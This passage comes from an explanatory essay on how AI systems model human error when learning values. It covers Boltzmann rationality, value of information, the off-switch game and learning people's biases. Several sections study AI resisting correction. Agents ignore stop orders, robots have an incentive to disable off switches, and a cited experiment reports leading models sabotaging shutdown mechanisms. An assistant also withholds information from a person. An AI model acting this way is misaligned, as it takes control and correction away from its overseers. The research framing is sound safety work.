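Ghosal and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a 10-by-10 grid with squares in four colours. The agent had to infer how much reward each colour carried, from 1,000 candidate reward functions, using a simulated person's five demonstrations, five comparisons, or five decisions about when to stop a robot. When the person was much less rational than β = 1, an agent that assumed β = 1 chose much worse paths than one that knew the true value. When the person was more rational than that, assuming β = 1 did little harm to the agent's choices, although its estimates of the rewards were less accurate.

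They also prove two results about overestimating β. The first is that the agent is more confident as the assumed β goes to infinity than when it is zero. With β = 0 and a uniform prior, it learns nothing from her choice. As β goes to infinity, it rules out every reward function under which her choice wasn't the best available. The proof doesn't cover the values in between, where confidence doesn't have to rise steadily.

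The second result concerns mistakes. If she chooses an option that is worse than the best one by d, then

P(her choice | true reward function) ≤ exp(−β × d)

where β is the value the agent assumes. When d is 1, the true reward function gives her mistake a probability of at most 37 per cent with β = 1 and at most 0.005 per cent with β = 10. An agent that overestimates β can therefore dismiss the truth because of a single slip.

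Even when a person makes no mistakes, a reward function that favours their choice by a wider margin than the true one does will fit better if the model uses a finite β. Ghosal and colleagues argue that underestimating β is safe in this case because the true reward function fits at least as well as any other, which isn't true in general. The case for underestimating β therefore depends more on the experiments than on this proof.

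In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrators with four values of the rationality parameter β, from nearly random to optimal, and had a learner assume each of the four values for each demonstrator. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. When there were few demonstrations, the learner did best if it underestimated the demonstrator's rationality. Overall, slight underestimates seemed to do better than overestimates.

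### Calibrating β on known rewards

A system can estimate β from a separate set of answers instead of guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues gave the simulated person four randomly chosen reward functions and asked for five answers to each. The agent knew these reward functions, so it could find the β that made the 20 answers most likely. Its estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average, and it then inferred unknown rewards almost as well as an agent that knew the true β.

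Calibration can help even when no value of β is correct. In one test, the person was short-sighted and also cared mainly about the best moment of a path. On a scale where 0 is as good as knowing her true rewards and 1 is no better than acting at random, the agent's regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a calibrated β, and 0.05 when the agent had an exact model of both biases. Calibration didn't help when the person was optimistic. It tends to fail when every candidate reward function fits the biased behaviour about equally well, because the behaviour then gives little evidence about which is right.

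When Ghosal and colleagues raised the assumed β to 5 for a short-sighted person, the agent did worse, and when they lowered it to 0.5, the agent's performance came closer to that of the calibrated agent. Some of the harm that Chan and colleagues found is therefore probably due to assuming a β as high as 10, and a Boltzmann model with a lower β might have done much better.

Calibrating one β per person or type of feedback still leaves out differences between individual answers. Horter and colleagues try to capture these differences by varying β from one comparison to the next.

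### Why a wrong β can be harmless in theory

Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β does no harm only seems to conflict with these experiments, because it assumes unlimited data and ignores the scale of the rewards, which is what a wrong β distorts. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same distortion in competitive games.

The agents in the experiments had very few answers to learn from. In the example with the 90 per cent prior, the agent that assumed β = 3 made many mistakes because it let one unreliable answer override good prior information. After 1,000 answers, either agent would choose correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, even if the person's true β was 0.2, because most of her answers would almost certainly be right, and together they would outweigh the prior.

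In the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, the agents also couldn't correct for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, because the squares of the four rewards always added up to 1. A fixed scale can cause errors even with unlimited data. Suppose a traveller gives saving time a weight of 0.6 and saving money a weight of 0.8. The agent's model correctly requires both weights to be positive and their squares to add up to 1. Its only data are her choices between two routes that cost the same, one of which saves a unit of time. With a true β of 0.5, she picks the faster route 57 per cent of the time. An agent that assumes β = 1 infers a weight of 0.3 for time, and so 0.95 for money. By these estimates, she cares about money three times as much as time, when she really cares about it only a third more.

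The theorem also requires a person's β to be the same in every situation. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead gives each feature of a task its own β, because someone demonstrating a task may neglect some features. For example, she may concentrate on moving a cup quickly and forget to keep it away from a laptop. A system with a single β would infer that she doesn't mind the cup being near the laptop, and more demonstrations of the same kind would strengthen that inference. Rescaling can't fix this, because the error changes how she seems to trade one feature off against another.

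### Which kind of feedback looks most informative

An agent that can choose what to ask also uses β to decide which kind of feedback would be most informative. Although a demonstration lets the person pick from every possible path rather than only two, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when β is high. When β is low, comparisons are more informative, even if the person is equally rational in both.

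A comparison has only two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information, while a good demonstration can narrow a thousand possible reward functions to a few. But a careless person may demonstrate any of a huge number of paths, most of which reveal little about what she wants. The agent can avoid this by asking her to compare two paths chosen to reveal a lot about what she wants.

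In one simulation, the person's true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons, but the agent assumed 1 for all three. Correcting the β it used to choose questions was especially important. Once it was asking for comparisons, interpreting them with too low a β did less damage. In another simulation, the agent assumed 10 for all three, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stopping the robot. The agent mostly asked for demonstrations whether it used the assumed or the true values, so correcting the β it used to interpret them mattered more.

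Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, spread over five assigned reward functions. The researchers made demonstrating difficult by running the game at six steps a second and letting the player's marker keep sliding unless the player pressed a key. For each reward function, they calibrated β on the other four. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved the agent's inferences from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The evidence of an improvement was strongest when the agent chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from the same seven people.

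## How does a wrong error model change the apparent value of asking?

An agent that can ask a person a question before it acts has to weigh the value of asking, which is the expected gain from hearing the answer first. The apparent value is the agent's estimate of this gain, which it can only calculate with its own error model. The actual value depends on how often the person gives each answer. If the two differ, the agent may ask someone whose answer makes its decision worse, or fail to ask someone who would have prevented a mistake.

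### Why free information never looks harmful

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to lose by collecting free information. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson, in 1931, and Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, had both anticipated the argument.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k, and E[U(a) | k] the expected value of action a after that answer. An agent that doesn't ask has to choose one action for every case, so it expects

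max over a of (sum over k of P(k) × E[U(a) | k])

An agent that asks can choose a different action for each answer, so it expects

sum over k of P(k) × (max over a of E[U(a) | k])

The second amount can't be smaller, because the agent could still take the same action whatever it heard. It is larger if some possible answer would make another action better.

The proof assumes that asking doesn't change the situation. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.

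True information can still do harm through bad luck. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone deciding whether to go out. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if windy and 1 if rainy, and she considers these equally likely, so she will stay in unless she learns more about the weather. She learns that it isn't raining, goes out, and finds that it is windy. She would have been better off not knowing, but such information helps her on average.

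When an agent has a wrong model of where answers come from, information can harm it on average, or even every time. Another of Pettigrew's examples can be framed as a guessing game. The numbers 1 to 4 stand in a circle, and a woman who knows the winning number names it together with its two neighbours. If the winner is 1, she says that it is 4, 1 or 2. An agent that only rules out 3 will give the even numbers a probability of two-thirds and bet on them. It will lose whichever number wins, because both neighbours of an odd number are even, and vice versa. If a bet wins 4 or loses 6, the agent expects to gain about 0.7 but always loses 6. Without her answer, it would have refused to bet. Her answer was true, and an agent that knew how she chose it could have worked out the winner.

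### What deferring to a person is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same reasoning to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either permits the action or switches the robot off.

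Let p(U) be the probability that she permits an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[p(U)U], because an action she forbids contributes nothing. Without her, the robot would act if E[U] was positive and switch itself off otherwise. So

value of deferring = E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes can't make things worse on average, because she permits only the good actions. If her decision is as unrelated to U as a lightning strike that happens to disable the robot, deferring can't help.

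A robot that assumes p̂ instead of p misjudges the value of deferring by

E[(p̂(U) − p(U)) × U]

since the other term is the same in both calculations. A mistake about how often she permits an action therefore matters in proportion to how good or bad the action is.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person being asked judges it correctly with probability q. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking first and acting only if she approves is worth 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10, or 10q − 4, so the value of asking is 10q − 6.

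| Believed q | True q | Apparent gain from deferring | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 3.5 | Defers | Loses 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.5 | Acts without asking | Forgoes 3.5 |

The negative figures don't contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers lets her decide, while an agent that only asks for advice can ignore it. If the agent believes that q is 0.55, a "no" lowers the probability that the action is good from 60 to 55 per cent, so it would act anyway, and the apparent value of asking is zero. But an agent that wrongly believes q is 0.95 will follow her advice, even though it is free to ignore it, and lose 0.5 on average.

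More generally, if an action is worth +s with probability P (at least a half) and −s otherwise, the value of deferring is s × (q − P). The agent should defer if she is more likely to be right than its own best guess. This explains why overrating people did more harm than underrating them in the earlier example, where the agent was 90 per cent sure what a woman preferred. When P is 0.9 and s is 10, deferring to someone who is no better than a coin toss loses 4, while ignoring someone who is always right loses 1. When P is 0.6, the losses are 1 and 4 respectively.

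She may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose she permits 95 per cent of good actions but also 80 per cent of bad ones, perhaps because the agent describes all its plans confidently. If the agent thinks she permits only 5 per cent of the bad ones, it expects to gain 3.5 by deferring but actually gains 0.5.

### The agent's confidence in its own judgement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The value of deferring is then

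σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

where p′(U) is how quickly the chance that she permits the action rises with its value. The first term is the benefit of her responding to what the action is really worth. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

The balance between them depends on both the robot's uncertainty and her errors. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth 1 on average, and her impression of the action's value is off by a normally distributed amount. The formula gives these values of deferring:

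| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | She makes no errors | Her typical error is 1 | Her typical error is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

A robot that is certain of U should defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool. The destination is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

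Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and making it defer more reduced its value by a larger amount when it had more actions to choose from.

### Twenty-five identical answers

The calculation becomes less reliable when an agent asks the same question many times. Suppose it starts with even odds that a plan is good and asks 25 people, each of whom it considers 70 per cent reliable. All 25 approve. If their errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the final odds are about 1.6 billion to 1. If all the answers depend on a single shared source of error, such as a misleading sentence in the description of the plan, the odds are only 7 to 3.

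The agent will stop asking, because a dissenting answer would only lower its odds to about 680 million to 1. Another opinion could actually be very valuable if it came from someone who doesn't share the error. If the stakes are 10 either way and this person is right 90 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 10 × (0.9 − 0.7), or 2.

The agent should have been suspicious of the unanimity. If 25 people are each 70 per cent reliable and make independent errors, they all agree only about once in 7,500 times. Suppose the agent had initially given a 1 per cent probability to the hypothesis that one shared error would drive all the answers. After 25 identical answers, it would be 99 per cent sure of that hypothesis, and only about 70 per cent sure that the plan was good.

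But the 25 people may also agree because they are much more reliable than the agent thought. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, they all agree 78 per cent of the time. If the agent also gave this hypothesis a starting probability of 1 per cent, it would end up about 83 per cent sure of the plan. To tell the two explanations apart, it could ask the same people about plans whose quality it already knows, or describe the plan differently to new people.

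### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection to relying on uncertainty to keep an agent under control, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure of a person's values has a reason to defer to her because her reaction is informative. Once it has learned everything it can from her, that reason disappears, even if the agent is still uncertain.

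Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide for itself.

If the agent's model is correct, this behaviour serves the person well, because the agent stops deferring only when it is more likely to be right than she is. But a wrong error model can make the agent nearly certain of something false, which is when she has most reason to stop it. Suppose the agent with odds of 1.6 billion to 1 is ordered to stop by someone it considers 95 per cent reliable. The order divides its odds by 19, to about 83 million to 1, and the agent carries on.

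Adding uncertainty about the error model would delay this but not necessarily prevent it. The agent learns which error model fits best the same way it learns about values, so it can also become certain of the wrong one.

### Which questions look worth asking

An agent that chooses its questions by their apparent value will tend to choose the ones it overrates. Suppose it can consult one of ten people about the action that has a 60 per cent chance of being good. All ten are right 70 per cent of the time, but the agent's estimates of their accuracy are typically off by ten percentage points. On average, its highest estimate will be about 85 per cent. Deferring to the person it rates highest therefore seems to be worth 2.5, although it is actually worth 1.

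The agent also chooses where its data come from. If its model is false, this choice can affect what it ends up believing, as in Steinhardt's example of fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose an agent wants to know the monetary value a woman places on A, and repeatedly offers her a choice between A and a sum of money. Under the Boltzmann model, her answers are most informative about the value of A when she is equally likely to choose either, so an agent looking for information will adjust the sum until she is.

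This protects it against a wrong β, because A and the sum must then be worth the same to her whatever β is. An agent that only ever offered her 2 less than A was worth could misjudge A's value. If her β is 0.5, she will choose A 73 per cent of the time, and an agent that assumes a β of 1 will conclude that A is worth only 1 more than the sum.

Choosing informative questions gives no such protection against bias. If a habit makes A look 0.5 better to her than it is, she will be equally likely to choose A or the sum when the sum is 0.5 more than A is worth. The agent will therefore overvalue A by 0.5, however many questions it asks.

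The agent may also assign no value to the question that would expose its mistake. If its model doesn't allow for the order of the options to affect answers, it predicts the same answers in either order. Asking again with the options swapped then looks no more useful than repeating the original question. Designers have to include the possibility of an order effect in the model, or program the agent to check its model regardless of how valuable asking appears.

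### Should a robot follow orders?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes one such check. In its model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot infers her values from these orders before deciding whether to comply. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and comfort. Only the person knows the weights. She is Boltzmann-rational, so some of her orders are mistakes.

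A robot with a correct model and prior does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided it acts on the posterior mean, which averages the possible weights according to their probabilities. The two do equally well only if the person giving orders never makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If she is careless, the robot gains more in the long run from overruling her but takes longer to learn what she wants.

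If the robot assumes the wrong rationality level β, the effect depends on how it estimates the weights. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. A wrong β only rescales these weights, so it doesn't change which action looks best. It can do so if the robot uses the posterior mean, which also depends on a prior, because β determines how quickly the person's orders outweigh that prior.

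The maximum-likelihood robot also follows her first order if at least one set of weights would make that order the best one and the limit on the size of the weights is high enough.

Leaving out features does more damage than a wrong β. Milli and colleagues simulated maximum-likelihood robots that chose among ten actions. When a robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, it obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more than necessary but eventually gained as much as it would have with the correct ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

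A robot can detect features missing from its model of a person's preferences by looking for orders it can't explain. Suppose there are three routes: one is slow and uncomfortable, one is average on both counts, and one is fast and comfortable. No weighting of speed and comfort alone makes the average route the best. If the person orders the robot to take it, she has either made a mistake or cares about something else, such as the view.

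The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking how many it could explain if each were the only order it had received. If its model has enough features, it should be able to explain nearly all of them. If it can't, it concludes that the model is wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

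The test can't detect a bias that looks like a preference. In the earlier example, a woman chose X because of its formatting, and the agent's false hypothesis predicted her choices exactly. A robot running this test would find nothing wrong, so it would stop obeying her at the same point as if its model were correct.

### When every possible reward favours going ahead

The error model isn't the only part of the calculation that can be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot whose programmers may have made a sign error in its set of possible reward functions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

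The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers wrote 2 + 52θ by mistake. With that error, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it always takes that action.

Letting the person order the robot to shut down doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth at least 2, so it ignores the order. Since θ is 1 in half of these cases, the robot causes a loss of 50 with a probability of 5 per cent, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the person does.

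The robot's family of reward functions is wrong here. The robot correctly assumes that she nearly always gives the best order, but under either value of θ it can only interpret an order to shut down as a mistake. In the off-switch formula, it is certain that U is positive, so deferring has no apparent value, however reliable she is.

### Agents that don't represent their uncertainty

An agent can see a benefit in asking only if it tracks its own uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that learns a person's values from a list of her choices. The robot then has to choose whether to try something new, keep things as they are, or let her decide. In their example, she chooses between risottos with different amounts of butter, and her choices are noisy when two risottos are similarly good.

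They prove that a robot that is certain of a person's values never gains by deferring to her if she makes mistakes. If deferring also has a drawback, such as the wait for her reply, a robot that is certain won't defer even to someone who is always right. If the robot is uncertain, the decision depends on how much it still has to learn about her values compared with how often she makes mistakes and how large the drawback of asking is.

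They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that used only its best estimate of her values never deferred. Three other robots tracked their uncertainty in different ways but made decisions similar to one another's.

These results complicate the case for maximum likelihood. It protects a robot's choice of action from a wrong β, but it produces a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, so a robot that relies on it assigns no value to asking questions. Ordinary RLHF reward models have the same limitation because they give each reply a single score.

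Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot knows how noisy the person's choices are and has the correct prior, so they don't test what happens when the robot's error model is wrong. They improve on an earlier paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which an irrational person always picks the worse option.

The way developers collect answers can also make people look less reliable than they are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone who has to choose between two replies she can't compare, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more honest. She may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will interpret this as carelessness, which lowers the apparent value of deferring to her.

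### When each side knows something different

Even an agent with a correct error model and a perfectly rational person to consult shouldn't always defer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that has some code for deleting a woman's files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

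| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. If it could tell her which kind of code it had, always asking would be optimal and worth 2.

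Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to defer to a person whose observations add nothing to its own. An assistant that wrongly believes it can see everything the person sees will therefore conclude that asking is pointless, no matter how rational it thinks the person is.

Giving the human more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, because she can now make better use of what she infers about the code from the assistant's decision to ask.

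An assistant's error model can also affect what it lets a person see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that if a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when she has complete information, an assistant may withhold some of it to make her decision easier. An assistant that underestimated her β could therefore hide information she would have used well.

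### Deferring as a rule

Designers can instead make an agent obey certain instructions regardless of what it calculates. The main argument for this is that an agent with a faulty model would otherwise use that same model to decide whether to listen to the person trying to correct it.

In Carey's example, if the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, the person can order the safe action and, if the robot ignores her, order it to shut down. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. It works even if she doesn't know what has gone wrong and the robot doesn't consider her reliable.

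Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could compensate for disobeying one. But writing such a priority into a language model's instructions may not be enough. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is meant to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

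An agent whose model is right can do worse under a rule of this kind. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that an action is worth +10 rather than −10, and the person who can stop it is right 95 per cent of the time. Waiting for her decision loses 0.4 on average. But if a faulty error model has inflated the agent's confidence and the real probability is 70 per cent, waiting gains 2.5. The rule is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 14 per cent. If the bad outcome were worth −100, waiting would be worthwhile even by the agent's own calculation.

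A robot that has to follow every order can never do better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. Requiring a robot to obey only orders to stop limits its performance less, since it can still use its own judgement until someone intervenes.

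Such a rule still depends on human judgement, because someone has to notice that something is wrong. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in confident replies would have had no reason to press a stop button.

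## Can a system learn people's biases instead of assuming them?

A system could try to infer a person's biases along with their values, so that its designers don't have to choose a complete error model in advance. But behaviour alone can't separate biases from values, so every such method still needs an assumption from outside the data. Some designers list the biases a person might have. Others let a neural network learn the biases and assume something more general, such as that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

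### Inferring biases from a list

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model of people who may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow looks worth $55 today, so they would rather have $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those look worth $3.44 and $3.23 today. When the thirtieth day comes, they will change their mind and take the $100.

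A naive discounter doesn't foresee such changes of mind, while a sophisticated one plans around them. In the main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, but the shortest route passes a donut shop and she stops for a donut. The model gives each place one value on arrival and another a step later, so it can represent food that is tempting at first but regretted afterwards.

Suppose a donut is worth 8 to Alice when she gets it and −4 a step later, while the café is worth 5 and then another 5. With k = 1, this is how the two look to her:

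| Where Alice is | Donut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the donut shop and 5 from the café | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| At the door of the donut shop, 2 steps from the café | 6 | 2.9 |

The café is worth more to her in total, 10 to 4, so she sets off for it. But when she reaches the donut shop, the donut looks better. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she predicts that she would give in and takes a slightly longer route that avoids the shop.

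The system observes only the route and has to work backwards:

1. It lists many possible people. Each is a combination of values for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, a k, a rationality level β, and a type (someone who doesn't discount, a naive discounter or a sophisticated one).
2. For each possible person, it calculates the probability that they would take the observed route.
3. It applies Bayes' rule, starting from a prior that treats all values within a fixed range as equally likely. The result is a joint probability for the person's values, beliefs and biases.

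From Alice's route, the system infers that she is either very erratic or a naive discounter. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, or she wouldn't have headed towards the café, but not so much more that she could resist the donut. If a noodle shop on Beth's route has closed, she may instead have made her detour because she wanted noodles, then settled for the café when she found the shop shut.

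Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 71 people explained either Alice's or Beth's route in their own words. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the model rated highest. People and the model both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone eat at a donut chain twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to reach the café. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of participants thought so too. A version of the model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise.

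The 54 per cent is weak evidence of agreement, because it was 27 people against 23. It does suggest that many people don't just count how often someone chooses each option. But matching human judges shows that the model is right only if the judges are right, and Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority.

The method avoids the impossibility theorem by considering only a few kinds of planner. It also assumes that Alice's real values are the undiscounted ones, which makes giving in to the donut a mistake by definition. Many people would accept that assumption in Alice's case. Making sure the planners include the right biases is harder. If Alice stopped because she had arranged to meet a friend at the donut shop, the model would have to attribute the stop to temptation, ignorance, taste or noise.

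### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such a list by training a neural network to act as the person's planner. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs the probability of each move. Its layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm, but training can change the details, so the network can learn to make the same planning mistakes as a particular person.

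A network this flexible could explain any behaviour with any reward function, so the researchers added two assumptions. The first, which they always kept, was that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. They tried two alternatives for the second.

The first is that the system knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks until the network reproduces her behaviour. For the other tasks, it holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network's output matches what she did.

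The second is that she is close to optimal. The system first trains the network on simulated people who plan perfectly, and uses it to make an initial guess at her rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour better. The network can move away from optimal planning during this step, but starting there makes it likely to end up at a nearby explanation rather than a perverse one.

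The tests used 14-by-14 grids and six types of simulated people. One type was unbiased, and the other five each had a different bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, planning only a few steps ahead, overestimating how likely a move is to go as expected, or underestimating it. Each type was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise. Each system received 8,000 examples of behaviour. When a system was given some of the rewards, it received them for 7,000 of these examples.

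The score is how much reward someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. Averaged over the six people in each column, the results were:

| Method | People without noise | People with noise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
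| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |

Overall, learning the planner beat the better of the two standard assumptions by 7 to 10 percentage points. But when people made no random errors, it did no better than assuming they were optimal, even though five of the six were biased. Much of the advantage came from not having to know in advance whether someone was noisy. Learning an actual bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. The system that knew some of their rewards scored about 99 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

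Using a neural network also has a drawback, because it only approximates planning. To measure the effect, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. For people without noise, the exact planner scored 96 per cent on average, well above the 87 per cent from either learning method. They conclude that a system loses far more through approximate planning than it gains by learning biases. That is true in these cases, but the exact planner scored only 48 per cent on people with noise, so it was worse overall than learning.

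Neural networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the loss from approximation is probably smaller now. The assumptions are a more lasting problem. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use different rules of thumb for each. A planner learned from how someone navigates may be wrong about how she saves for retirement. It would also be very hard to collect a person's behavior on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, though simulating it is easy.

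Shah and colleagues dropped the second assumption by training a network and rewards together from a random start. In grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted the unbiased person's moves correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. But acting on its inferred rewards earned only 3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 89 per cent for the other version. A developer who chose between the two by testing their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

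### Mistakes that repeat

People often repeat the same mistake. The standard Boltzmann model can't represent this if the reward function is known, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still predicts that she will probably take the best route on the fifth day.

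They propose that people choose a whole policy rather than each action or path:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β × J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward expected from following policy π. A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but she sticks to whichever she has, so her earlier actions are evidence about her later ones.

In a simplified version, suppose the shorter route is better by 1 and β = 1. The standard model gives her a 27 per cent chance of taking the longer route each day, whatever she did before. A habit model could instead assume that she adopts one route as her habit, with a 27 per cent chance that it is the longer one, and follows it on 90 per cent of days. After four days on the longer route, the odds that it is her habit are about 2,400 to 1, so the habit model predicts a chance of about 90 per cent that she will take it again.

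In most environments there are far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore approximate the distribution in three steps:

1. They train a neural network that takes the current situation and a list of random numbers. Each list makes the network follow a different policy.
2. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and also for variety among them. A second network measures the variety by trying to tell these policies apart from ones drawn without regard to reward.
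3. They sample 50,000 policies, record how each one plays, and train a third network to predict the next action from everything the player has done so far.

These steps require the reward function but no human data. The researchers also chose a starting distribution that favours consistent policies, in which a person usually does the same thing in the same situation.

The method was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The new model used data only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes, but it predicted actions nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human players.

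The comparison with chance makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay" (the player did nothing), so a model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the Boltzmann model did better, but it still did worse than the other two.

They also used each model to train an artificial partner, then tested the partners with a simulated human player. Partners trained with the new model did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Letting a partner remember the player's earlier actions made little difference. The improvement may therefore come from practising with a wide variety of players rather than adapting to one player's habits. However, Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

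In these experiments, the model was given the players' rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan expect a model that predicts people better to infer their rewards better too, but leave this to future work. Better predictions don't guarantee better inference, as the networks of Shah and colleagues show.

The idea could still make a system less overconfident. Suppose a system initially assigns equal probability to the longer route being better for the woman by 1 and to the shorter route being better for her by 1. Under the standard model with β = 1, after she takes the longer route for four days, the odds that she prefers it are 55 to 1, and each further day multiplies them by 2.7. Under the habit model, the odds are only 2.7 to 1 and never rise above that however long she continues, because her repeated choices count as roughly one decision. This prevents the system from becoming certain that the habit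 isn't a mistake, although the system still can't determine whether it is one.

### Predicting millions of choices

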